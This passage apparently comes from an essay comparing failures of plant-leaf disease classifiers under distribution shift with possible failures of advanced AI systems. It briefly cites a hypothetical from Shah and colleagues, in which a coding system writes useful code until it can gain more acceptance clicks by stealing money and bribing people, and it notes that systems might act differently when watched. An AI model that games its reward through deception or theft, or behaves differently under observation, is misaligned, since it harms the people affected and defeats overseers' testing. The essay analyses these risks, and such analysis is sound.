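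The trials also provide no evidence about deception. In a hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues, a programming system's real aim is to make people click the button that accepts its code. It writes useful code until it can get more clicks by stealing money and bribing people. A leaf classifier has no comparable reason to behave differently during a test. Failure rates on farms therefore cannot be used to estimate failure rates for such systems, which also learn from far more data than most plant models.

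Failures under such favourable conditions are still informative. PlantVillage's labels were unusually reliable, yet models trained on them misclassified most photographs from elsewhere. If a high score on familiar cases can mislead people who can check every leaf, it should be trusted less when errors take years to appear or the system might act differently when watched.

Greater scale reduces this concern but does not remove it. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection. Its average accuracy on images with altered contrast was 46.2%, compared with 9.1% for the smaller network. But accuracy still varied about 20 times as much between copies of the larger network on those images as on ordinary ones.

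The reply is weaker for failures that come from the camera. A language model has no equivalent of a seedling that covers only a few pixels, or of a virus that leaves no mark on the leaf. The more relevant failures are those where the image contained the necessary information, as with the brown streak photographs that experts could diagnose and the Nuru app could not.
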